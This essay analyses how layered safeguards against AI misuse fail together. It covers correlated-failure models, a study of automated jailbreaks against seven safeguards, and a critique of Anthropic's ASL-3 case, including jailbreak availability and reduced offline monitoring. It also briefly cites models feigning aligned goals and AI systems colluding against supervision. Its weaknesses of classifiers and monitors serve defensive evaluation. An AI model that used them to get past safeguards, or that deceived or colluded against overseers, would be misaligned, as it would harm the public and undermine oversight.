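Suppose two layers each miss 10 percent of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 1 percent of the requests get past both. If their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the share is 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. Adding the second layer then cuts the miss rate from 10 percent to 5.5 percent, instead of to 1 percent. Positive correlation reduces the second layer's contribution, but the layer still adds something as long as it blocks any request that the first one misses.

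The same correlation can mean different things depending on how often each layer fails. In the earlier example, refusal training missed one attempt in 10 and the classifier one in 100. If every attempt that beat the classifier also beat refusal training, refusal training would add nothing, even though ρ would be only 0.30. If two layers each miss 10 percent of attempts and ρ is again 0.30, 3.7 percent get past both, so adding the second layer still lowers the miss rate by 6.3 percentage points.

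With 1,000 attempts a year and a limit of five successes, refusal training and the classifier together meet the limit easily if they fail independently. Once the correlation between their failures, ρ, passes about 0.13, the two layers are no longer sufficient to meet the limit, though both are still necessary.

### Programs that fail together

The best-known evidence on this question comes from ordinary software. In multi-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's answer. This method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar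 data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs. Twenty-three programs were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

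Several programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. These mistakes appeared at both universities.

Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that some of them misstated what it did. The original paper concludes that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but it does not dismiss the method. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that groups of three voting programs from the experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse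 than some single programs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Even when two programs were in different languages and both failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of 146 pairs. The most common mistake was computing the wrong kind of circle around three points.

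Majority voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, one of which failed 10,469 times. Voting did little about the shared mistake, because a group still gives the wrong answer when two of its programs make that mistake. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group failed 419 times, which was also the most that any group failed.

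### Some requests are harder for every layer

Programs can fail together even if nobody copies anyone else's work. Littlewood and colleagues explain this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. The difficulty of an input is the probability that a program chosen at random, from all those that developers might write, will fail on it. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently. Over all inputs together, they do not:

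P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, one program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37 percent. Independent failures would coincide on only 0.003 percent.

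The model can also describe safeguards. Suppose every layer stops the easiest 80 percent of harmful requests, but each independently misses half of the hard 20 percent. Each layer then misses 10 percent of all harmful requests. A quarter of the hard requests, or 5 percent of the total, get past two layers. That is five times the 1 percent expected if the layers' failures were independent across all requests.

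A third layer of the same kind would reduce this to 2.5 percent. It would only reduce the figure from 1 percent to 0.1 percent if the layers failed independently. The third layer contributes more in the correlated stack because more gets past the first two. If the limit is 3 percent, the third layer is necessary when the layers tend to miss the same requests, but unnecessary when they fail independently. A developer who wrongly assumes independence could therefore drop a layer needed to meet the limit.

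In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs built by different methods, each with its own measure of difficulty:

P(both fail) = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance of the two difficulties

If requests that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair misses fewer requests than it would if the layers failed independently. Suppose each layer misses half of the 20 percent of requests that are hard for it and catches the rest, and no request is hard for both. Each layer still misses 10 percent of requests, but none gets past both. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming such an ideal result for a real system, so developers have to measure how often the layers fail together.

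A less accurate second layer may be the better choice if its misses overlap less with the first layer's. If each layer misses 10 percent of requests and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5 percent of requests get past both. When the second layer misses 30 percent, but independently of the first, only 3 percent get past both.

### One cause that defeats several layers

Layers can also fail together through a common-cause failure, which Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines as two or more items failing within a specified time because of a single shared cause. For AI safeguards, the cause might be a weakness in a model that several layers use, or one wrong setting that switches off two of them.

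Engineers often represent this with the beta-factor model, which dates from 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables every component in the group. The remaining failures are independent. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, then approximately:

P(all fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, two layers fail together 1.8 percent of the time, three layers 1.07 percent and four layers 1.01 percent. As in the earlier example of a technique that defeats every text-reading safeguard, adding layers of this kind can't bring the risk below the probability of the common cause, which is 1 percent here.

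The value of a third layer therefore depends on why the first two fail together. In the example with hard requests, each layer missed 10 percent and both missed 5 percent. A beta-factor model with β = 0.47 gives almost the same figures. But a third layer lowers the joint miss rate by 2.5 percentage points if the cause is shared difficulty, and by only about 0.3 points if it is a common event. We can't tell which cause applies from the correlation between the first two layers.

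Nuclear engineers estimate the parameters of such models from records of past failures. They also use more detailed ones, such as the alpha-factor model, which estimates how often a failure event disables exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. AI developers have few such records, so they would have to choose β mostly by judgement.

### Three questions about AI safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure shared failure directly. They point out that "do two layers fail together?" can mean three different things:

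- Can an attacker obtain help with the same harmful tasks past both layers, if each attack is tailored to one layer?
- Do both layers miss the same prompt?
- What gets past the whole stack when the attacker has to beat all of it at once?

Researchers who attack each layer separately and then compare the results are answering the first question, while the formula with ρ applies to the second. The two answers can differ greatly, because a prompt tailored to beat one layer may be easy for another to catch. Neither answers the third question, because layers in a stack can change the inputs that other layers receive.

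Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023:

- A likelihood filter blocks text that the model itself finds improbable.
- An anomaly check looks for unusual text without using a model.
- A guard model, which is a separate language model, judges whether requests and answers are harmful.
- Two probes read the model's internal activity, one early in the network and one midway through it.
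- A refusal prompt gives the model standing instructions that encourage it to refuse.
- An aggregator runs several slightly altered copies of each request and returns an answer of the kind that the majority of them produce.

The experiment used 100 harmful tasks and two automated attacks tailored to the safeguard being tested. One attack searched through many variants of a prompt. The other used a language model to write the prompts and tried about one-thirtieth as many. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless requests that went unanswered.

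| Safeguard | Long search | Attack led by a language model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 | 8 |
| Likelihood filter | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| Anomaly check | 74 | 24 | 8 |
| Early probe | 75 | 21 | 15 |
| Middle probe | 73 | 21 | 26 |
| Refusal prompt | 75 | 7 | 39 |
| Aggregator | 65 | 19 | 20 |
| Guard model | 3 | 19 | 26 |

### Comparing two runs of the same attack

If two safeguards fail on the same tasks, they may share a weakness, or the model may be more willing to help with those tasks. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran the long search three times against the model with no safeguards and compared which tasks succeeded. The correlation between pairs of runs averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, which shared weaknesses in safeguards can't explain.

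The 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Only five pairs exceeded the control value of 0.62, by at most 0.026, which is well within the variation between runs. The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations of at most 0.11, because the guard model blocked almost everything, leaving few failures to compare. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that they can't distinguish any pair from the control.

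The safeguards' failures are strongly correlated, so this doesn't show that the safeguards are independent. But the correlation is no stronger than the one between two attacks on an unprotected model. When the researchers adjusted for how easily each task succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Differences in difficulty therefore account for much of the correlation, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The automated grader was sometimes inconsistent, so one of the researchers relabelled some of the model's answers by hand, and the conclusion stayed the same.

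Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from all the searches and gave the same 800 prompts to every safeguard. Neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe blocked any prompts. Both passed on whatever the model answered, so their results had a correlation of exactly 1. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. Without a comparison with the unprotected model, a reader could mistake the two inactive layers for working layers that share a weakness.

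As in the guardrail tests described earlier, a layer can block many prompts but add little protection. On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. But the results with the probe had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

### Which layer matters depends on the attack

In the long search, the guard model cut attack success from 74 to 3 percent, far more than any other safeguard did. But it let through 19 percent of the attacks led by a language model, even though these made far fewer attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that the guard model flagged the long search's prompts as attempts to get around the safeguards, whereas the attacks led by a language model made their requests look harmless.

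The second attack succeeded only 22 percent of the time with no safeguard, so the guard model's measured benefit was three points, small enough to be chance. The refusal prompt, which had made no visible difference in the long search, cut the second attack's success rate by 15 points. A developer who tested only the long search would have kept the guard model and dropped the refusal prompt, but might have done the opposite after testing only the second attack. A developer has to consider more than one kind of attacker before claiming that either safeguard is unnecessary.

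### The assembled stack

With all seven safeguards running, 2.3 percent of the long search's attacks on Vicuna succeeded. With the guard model alone, 3 percent succeeded, and the experiment was too small to tell these results apart. The researchers therefore also tested the other six safeguards without the guard model.

In the separate tests, all six layers failed together on 47 percent of tasks, so the six-layer stack was predicted to let through 47 percent. It actually let through 57 percent. The best single layer had let through 65 percent, so the other five added only about 7 points of protection instead of the predicted 17. On Llama-2, the same six layers let through 6.3 percent, compared with a prediction of 1.3 percent.

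Multiplying the six separate rates from the table would have given a much worse estimate, about 14 percent for Vicuna. Each rate already includes the model's own resistance, which stops 26 percent of attacks with no safeguard present, so multiplying the rates counts that resistance six times. Developers can make the same error with any layers they test around a model already trained to refuse.

The seven safeguards together also refused 83 percent of harmless requests. Only 60 percent had been refused by at least one safeguard in separate tests, so the full stack refused another 23 percent that every safeguard had allowed. Some safeguards change how the model produces its answer, and combining them caused new refusals. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused all but two. Its low attack success rate therefore came from a system that hardly anyone could have used.

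### How far these results apply

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat were small and old by 2026, and the study used only single-message attacks on one set of tasks. A frontier developer therefore can't use its numbers to estimate how strongly the layers around a much larger current model are correlated. But the results show that testing layers separately can give a poor estimate for the assembled stack, and that the error can favour the developer.

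The study's method also works poorly when safeguards are strong. On Llama-2, the long search succeeded on only 15 percent of tasks without safeguards, and the correlation between two runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too variable to serve as a control. None of the 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded, but the stack also refused every harmless request. A frontier developer whose classifier rarely fails would have even fewer failures to compare.

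Such a developer can test the whole stack without estimating the correlations, but this takes many attempts. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99 percent confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure, and fewer than one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. These figures apply only if the tests resemble real use, so they don't cover attackers who later change their methods.

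### When the layers are language models

Refusal training, guard models and monitoring often depend on language models, which tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions, and that the errors of more accurate models were more correlated. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor bought from another company will fail independently of the developer's own model.

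Different models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. For human forecasters, the typical range is 0.1 to 0.3. The models' correlations were about the same without the questions whose answers some of them may have seen in training.

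*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

For safeguards, this last figure may matter more than the vote's result, because one layer that recognises a harmful request is enough to block it. A group of models that performs poorly when voting might therefore still work well as layered safeguards. But any layer can also block a harmless request by mistake, so adding models to catch the last few attacks may cause many more false refusals.

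None of these three studies tested safeguards. Agreement on the same wrong answer is also less informative for classifiers that only output "harmful" or "harmless", because two that are both wrong about a request must agree. Developers need to know how often both are wrong about the same request. The forecasting result is closer to measuring this, but it comes from a different task and older models.

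### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Developers also want several protections against a model that pursues harmful goals of its own. Dung and Mai (2025) asked in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether the techniques for preventing this would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques against seven failure conditions, using arguments and earlier research rather than new experiments.

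Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods. One trains a model on human judgements of its answers, another uses judgements by an AI, and the third has a weaker AI or a human supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai conclude that all three could fail under five of the conditions:

- AI capabilities become very high or advance in sudden jumps.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
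- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but differently in new situations.

The two techniques that can rely on an AI supervisor could also fail if the AI systems colluded. The remaining condition, that developers are unwilling to make the sacrifices safety requires, threatens none of the three techniques because they require relatively small sacrifices. A developer who listed these techniques as three independent layers would therefore overstate the protection. Dung and Mai's analysis gives no probabilities for the conditions or the failures, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the overstatement.

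Dung and Mai see more promise in pairing techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to share human goals. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so it doesn't depend on a judge or on two systems not colluding. They suggest that the two techniques together could cover almost all of the seven conditions, although both could still fail if the model behaved differently outside training. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a frontier model.

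Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and parts of it are inconsistent. In iterated amplification, a human breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result. Dung and Mai write that this technique may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but they mark it as not vulnerable to either in their summary table. If the table is right, iterated amplification is one of the best complements to current training, but if the text is right, it may share two of that training's most serious weaknesses.

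## What do published misuse safety cases show about each layer?

Few outsiders can test a frontier developer's full set of safeguards, so most readers have to rely on what the developer publishes. The first detailed public case for misuse safeguards is the report Anthropic released in May 2025 alongside Claude Opus 4. In it, Anthropic argues that the model's safeguards against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons meet AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard the company had set in advance.

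### A layering rule without a risk limit

The ASL-3 standard calls for several layers of defence, each of which should catch attempts that get past the earlier ones. A layer that stops only what earlier layers already stop adds nothing, so it would break this rule. But the rule concerns the purpose of a layer, so a developer can satisfy it without measuring how many attempts get past the earlier layers.

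Anthropic's response to the rule puts its safeguards in two groups. The first group, refusal training and real-time classifiers, blocks harmful exchanges. The second detects jailbreaks that get past both, through a bounty programme, threat intelligence (outside firms that watch forums and black markets), offline monitoring and red-teaming. Detection reduces risk only if Anthropic acts on what it finds, a step it calls rapid response.

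An earlier plan, outlined in October 2024 and included in Anthropic's online policy history (Anthropic, 2026), had a different structure. It had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower classifiers that examine conversations afterwards, and jailbreak detection with rapid response. The slower classifiers would also supply new attack patterns to the real-time classifiers and alert the response team to new jailbreaks, so removing them would have weakened the second and fourth layers as well.

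The ASL-3 standard requires safeguards that are robust to persistent misuse, which Anthropic takes to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. The standard sets no numerical limit on risk, and Anthropic says it can't yet confidently estimate the probability of a catastrophe or the damage it would do. A reader can therefore check whether removing a layer would leave a likely path without a significant obstacle, but not whether it would push the risk over a limit.

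A model that can't help with a weapon needs no special safeguards against that harm. Opus 4 was a borderline case, and Anthropic introduced the stricter protections as a precaution while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 2.53 times as high as those with only internet access, which was below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8. Expert testers were more worried and noted substantially higher risk in parts of the process. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 reached 1.70, and Anthropic runs it without the ASL-3 classifiers. If Opus 4 was not dangerous enough to need ASL-3, none of the layers it added was necessary.

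### Seven routes and the safeguards against them

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. It expects attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a technique that works only once wouldn't help them much. The May 2025 report lists seven ways an attacker might get the help they need.

| What the attacker does | Safeguards that Anthropic relies on |
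|---|---|
| 1. Uses a strong universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | Classifiers make such jailbreaks rare; the bounty, threat intelligence and red-teaming reveal them; rapid response repairs the weakness |
| 2. Finds a strong universal jailbreak and keeps it private | Classifiers; the chance that someone else soon finds and reports it; rapid response |
| 3. Buys a private jailbreak | The same, plus the risk of detection on the black market |
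| 4. Abuses an exemption from the classifiers | Vetting; monitoring of exempt customers; searches for leaked access keys; security requirements |
| 5. Steals the model weights | Weight security |
| 6. Uses a stolen copy that someone else has released | Weight security; action to shut the copy down |
| 7. Asks questions that look harmless | Classifiers |

The classifiers guard four of the seven routes, vetting guards only the fourth route, and weight security guards only the fifth and sixth. None of these safeguards can replace another, so the table gives a good reason to have each one. It gives less support for each of the measures for noticing jailbreaks, because the bounty, threat intelligence and red-teaming do similar work on the first three routes, and Anthropic doesn't estimate what any one of them adds to the other two.

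Anthropic's clearest argument for necessity concerns the first route. Many public jailbreaks defeat refusal training in most AI models, and the report cites three papers on them. An attacker facing only refusal training could therefore get lasting help fairly easily. This is a sound reason to add other safeguards, but it supports the new ones only as a group. It also doesn't show whether refusal training still contributes anything once the classifiers are running.

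The February 2026 *Risk Report* has eight routes, but Anthropic redacted the new one. Outsiders can't tell which safeguards guard it.

### Evidence for the classifiers

The best-known test of the classifiers was a public challenge to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. They each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 hours on average. After getting seven answers, they still needed at least three hours to get the last one. In an earlier exercise, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced as much detail as an unguarded model would.

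The challenge shows that one answer is much easier to get than eight, which supports the classifiers if attackers need dozens of answers. But Anthropic doesn't report how long the same questions take without classifiers, so a reader can't tell how many of the 50 hours the classifiers added. The company also warns that it deployed different classifiers, which were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. According to Anthropic's companion report, the deployed classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, not the chemical weapons in the challenge.

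Before release, Anthropic tested the new classifiers with automated attacks. The classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 biology questions. They also blocked 98.3 percent of a set of attacks that had succeeded in earlier testing, compared with 93.1 percent for the previous system. Testers had designed those attacks against an early version, so the result doesn't show how well the new classifiers would block attacks adapted to them.

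Jailbreaks also tend to make the answers worse. Graders counted the useful details in each answer from the challenge. Passing jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points over the eight questions, and an unguarded model averaged 7.0. Anthropic says the unguarded score was "consistently much higher", but on the second question the jailbreaks scored higher, 4.8 to 4.4. Testers moved on as soon as they had a passing answer, so some could probably have scored higher.

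In a small trial, Anthropic asked 24 people with a science background but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group with the safeguarded model did about as well as the internet-only group, and the group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than both.

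This suggests that the safeguards still helped even when bypassed, because the jailbreak made the model's answers worse. With eight people in each group, however, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that others degrade answers as much. The trial compared the whole set of safeguards with none, so it doesn't show how much refusal training and the classifiers each contributed.

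### Evidence for the other layers

Rapid response has the clearest result of any single layer. Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming into an earlier and a later half, used a language model to write variations on the earlier attacks, and retrained the classifier on them. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. The retrained classifier also blocked 21.5 percent of one set of difficult but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9 percent.

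The later attacks came from the same exercise as the earlier ones, and the attackers never faced the retrained classifier. The twentyfold improvement therefore shows how well retraining works against similar attacks. Anthropic expects some future attacks to need entirely new defences.

The table compares the published evidence for each layer in May 2025 and February 2026.

| Layer | May 2025 | February 2026 |
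|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Public jailbreaks defeat it in most models | The same argument |
| Real-time classifiers | Hours of effort in the challenge; share of test attacks blocked | No publicly known universal jailbreaks since May 2025 |
| Rapid response | Attack success cut from 11 to 0.53 percent | Repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped |
| Bounty | Together with other red-teaming, revealed a few jailbreaks | More than 100 active testers a month on average; more jailbreaks found |
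| Threat intelligence | A description of its purpose | No universal jailbreaks found in private spaces |
| Offline monitoring | A description of its purpose | A decision to give it less priority |
| Vetting of exempt users | A description of the process | The number of exemptions; tighter rules for granting them |

Most of the numbers concern the classifiers and their repair. For the other layers, Anthropic mostly describes what it does, which is hard to convert into an amount of risk. It acknowledges, for example, that its threat intelligence firms may have found nothing because they couldn't get into the places where people trade jailbreaks.

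Vetting may need stronger evidence as more users become exempt from the classifiers. By February 2026, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic was also willing to exempt any number of US government users with security clearances. It has not published an estimate of how often its vetting would reject a malicious applicant.

The number of jailbreaks Anthropic would have missed or found later without the bounty would show how much the bounty adds. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report's August 2026 edition, that the UK's AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, dropping AISI's testing might cause Anthropic to miss or delay finding more jailbreaks than dropping the bounty would, although that also depends on how many of the same jailbreaks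 both would find.

### One day in five to ten

In May 2025 Anthropic estimated that strong, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". That is 10 to 20 percent of the time at most. The company doesn't show how it reached this figure, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on. If only one such jailbreak is available at a time, then:

share of time available = (days to notice + days to repair) ÷ days between new jailbreaks

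Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but fixing a flaw that requires a new kind of defence could take weeks or months. Suppose a new public jailbreak appears every 70 days.

| Days to notice | Days to repair | Share of time available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 16% |
| 14 | 1 | 21% |
| 14 | 10 | 34% |
| 1 | 42 | 61% |

If a jailbreak went unnoticed for two weeks, the share of time a jailbreak is available would rise above Anthropic's range, even if the repair took only a day. The classifiers mainly affect how often jailbreaks appear, and the other measures affect how long they last. If weaker classifiers let a new jailbreak appear every week, even the fastest response in the table would leave one available 29 percent of the time. Staying within a 20 percent limit therefore requires both the classifiers and a quick response.

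The estimate is most reassuring if attackers need help over a long period. At these rates, someone who needs answers on 20 separate days would have to wait 100 to 200 days, while someone who could collect everything in one day would only have to wait for the next jailbreak. Anthropic says it is less confident in its safeguards against this kind of short, intensive use.

By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreaks in the roughly nine months since the classifiers' launch, which was better than the estimate. If such jailbreaks appear at random and on average less than 90 days apart, the chance of a gap that long is less than 5 percent. At one every 90 days, Anthropic would have to notice and repair each within 18 days to keep a public jailbreak available less than 20 percent of the time. Repairs were worse than the estimate, since Anthropic reported that fixing privately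 found jailbreaks had taken longer than it had hoped. It didn't give the times, so readers can't tell whether it would have met the 18-day limit.

The estimate also assumes that the classifiers are running. Anthropic considers a classifier outage somewhat worse than a period with an available jailbreak, and expected outages to be rare. The Next Web reported an eleven-month gap on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which was far outside the estimate for that traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links that gap to Anthropic's decision to change its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

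### Why Anthropic gave offline monitoring less priority

In May 2025 Anthropic called offline monitoring "an important backstop". The monitors check conversations afterwards, so they can use more computing power than the real-time classifiers and perform better, but they can't intervene right away. Anthropic planned to use them to find new jailbreaks and to measure how often the classifiers let attacks through or blocked harmless requests.

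Nine months later, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it hadn't found this monitoring "actionable enough to prioritize". It published no other explanation. It didn't say whether the monitors still run, how many alerts they raised or how many of those were genuine, and it didn't compare the risk before and after the change.

The most useful figure would be the number of jailbreaks that monitoring found first. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it would test its monitors on the accounts of bounty participants to assess how well they identified people who had bypassed the classifiers. The *Risk Report* gives no result from this test.

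"Not actionable" could describe different problems. The monitors may have found only jailbreaks that the bounty had already revealed, in which case they added little. They may have raised too many false alarms for staff to check, or staff may have had no quick way to act on a real one. In either of the last two cases, monitoring might still be valuable if Anthropic improved the filtering or the response. A lack of useful alerts is also weak evidence against monitoring that is meant as a backstop for rare events.

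The change matters most for the second route in the table above, where an attacker finds a jailbreak and keeps it private. The bounty and threat intelligence can reveal that jailbreak only if somebody else finds it or the attacker shares it. Monitoring, however, can detect the attacker's own conversations. Anthropic reasonably replies that even extensive red-teaming finds few universal jailbreaks, and that many exploit the same weaknesses. Fixing known jailbreaks may therefore also block some that nobody has reported, though Anthropic doesn't estimate how many.

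For the fourth route, the *Risk Report* still relies on monitoring of exempt customers, so readers can't tell how much monitoring Anthropic cut back. Before deploying a major change to its classifiers, the company generally runs a dedicated bounty to check that the new version is robust. It reports no similar check for the change to monitoring.

Anthropic has since put more emphasis on monitoring for other purposes. It lists offline monitoring among its layers against misuse for cyberattacks in a post about the return of Claude Fable 5. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced wider offline monitoring of AI agents inside the company. Neither statement shows whether monitoring customers' biology conversations adds any protection beyond the classifiers.

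According to thezvi, the internal system has a second stage that filters the first monitors' alerts and cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, so staff can review around 50 cases a week. In two of the tests, however, the second stage also discarded most of the genuine detections.

### Running a risk model without one layer

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues contains a way to estimate what a layer adds. Their "uplift model" treats safeguards as a cost in time. Attackers have to spend some of their time evading the safeguards, and those who run out of patience give up. The model calculates expected yearly damage as:

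R = *a* × *D* × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all. (The paper's formula for the second term uses the success curve for an unguarded assistant, but its definitions call for the curve without one.)

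To include the safeguards, the developer shifts the success curve. Suppose an attacker makes Q requests per week and needs r requests. This takes r/Q weeks with an unguarded assistant. If evading the safeguards takes a further E(r) weeks, then:

p(with safeguards, at r/Q + E(r) weeks) = p(without safeguards, at r/Q weeks)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. To find one layer's marginal contribution, a developer could repeat the red-team exercise with that layer switched off, rerun the model with the new E(r), and measure the increase in R. Clymer and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it would require changing only E(r) in their model.

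In an invented example, attackers make 16 attempts a year. An attempt can succeed only if the attacker persists for as long as it takes, and then has a one in ten chance. Half of the remaining attackers give up every ten weeks. Refusal training and the classifiers together add 20 weeks to the time an attempt takes, and account bans add another ten. The bans depend on the classifiers' alerts, so switching off the classifiers also disables the bans.

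| Setting | Weeks needed | Successes a year | Increase over no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50 | 0.05 | – |
| Assistant with no safeguards | 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| All safeguards | 40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Without refusal training | 38 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Without account bans | 30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Without classifiers | 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

If the developer accepts an increase of at most 0.10 successes a year, the classifiers and the bans are necessary to meet that threshold, but refusal training isn't. The value of a delay also depends on what is already in place. The first ten weeks of delay prevent 0.40 successes a year, while the third ten weeks prevent only 0.10. A fourth ten weeks would make using the assistant no faster than working without one, so attackers would have no reason to use it and any further delay would add no protection.

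Besides account banning, Clymer and colleagues suggest separately evaluating the repair of newly found weaknesses. In their example, the developer makes repairs every 24 hours. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could get all the answers in a few hours, before any repair, whereas a real attacker would spread the questions over months. In the test, the developer therefore also makes a repair after every three successful requests. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can create variations of each one and give them to several testers, making the benefit of repairs easier to measure.

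The model can also estimate the benefit of noticing jailbreaks early. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk takes three months to exceed the limit because attacks take time, so a developer who responds within one month keeps the risk below it. Clymer and colleagues chose both periods for illustration.

Suppose a repair takes four weeks and the bounty would reveal the jailbreak after ten. The total of 14 weeks is just over three months, so the risk exceeds the limit. If offline monitoring reveals the jailbreak after two weeks, the total is six weeks and the risk stays below the limit, so monitoring is necessary. If the bounty would reveal the jailbreak after four weeks, the total is only eight weeks without monitoring, so monitoring isn't necessary. Anthropic could have supported its decision about monitoring with a calculation like this.

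The model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. One safeguard in the example is reporting users to the police, which might deter some people from trying or lead to their arrest. The model would leave out those effects and so understate the safeguard's benefit. Clymer and colleagues also describe it as a toy model with very uncertain inputs and say it is hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests.

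### Results with and without a safeguard

Anthropic has published one direct comparison for its classifiers, in which they cut Claude's jailbreak rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026) relays the result from a company post in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the first version of these classifiers required 23 percent more computation and had a refusal rate of 0.38 percent on ordinary traffic.

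The classifiers' marginal contribution in that test was 81.6 percentage points. Refusal training alone stopped 14 percent of attacks, so it added between 0 and 14 points to the classifiers' protection, assuming that the model kept its refusal training throughout the test and would have complied with every attack without it. It added nothing if the classifiers would have stopped all of those attacks too, and 14 points if they would have missed them all, since 18.4 percent of attacks would then have succeeded without refusal training. If the two layers failed independently, refusal training added about 0.7 points.

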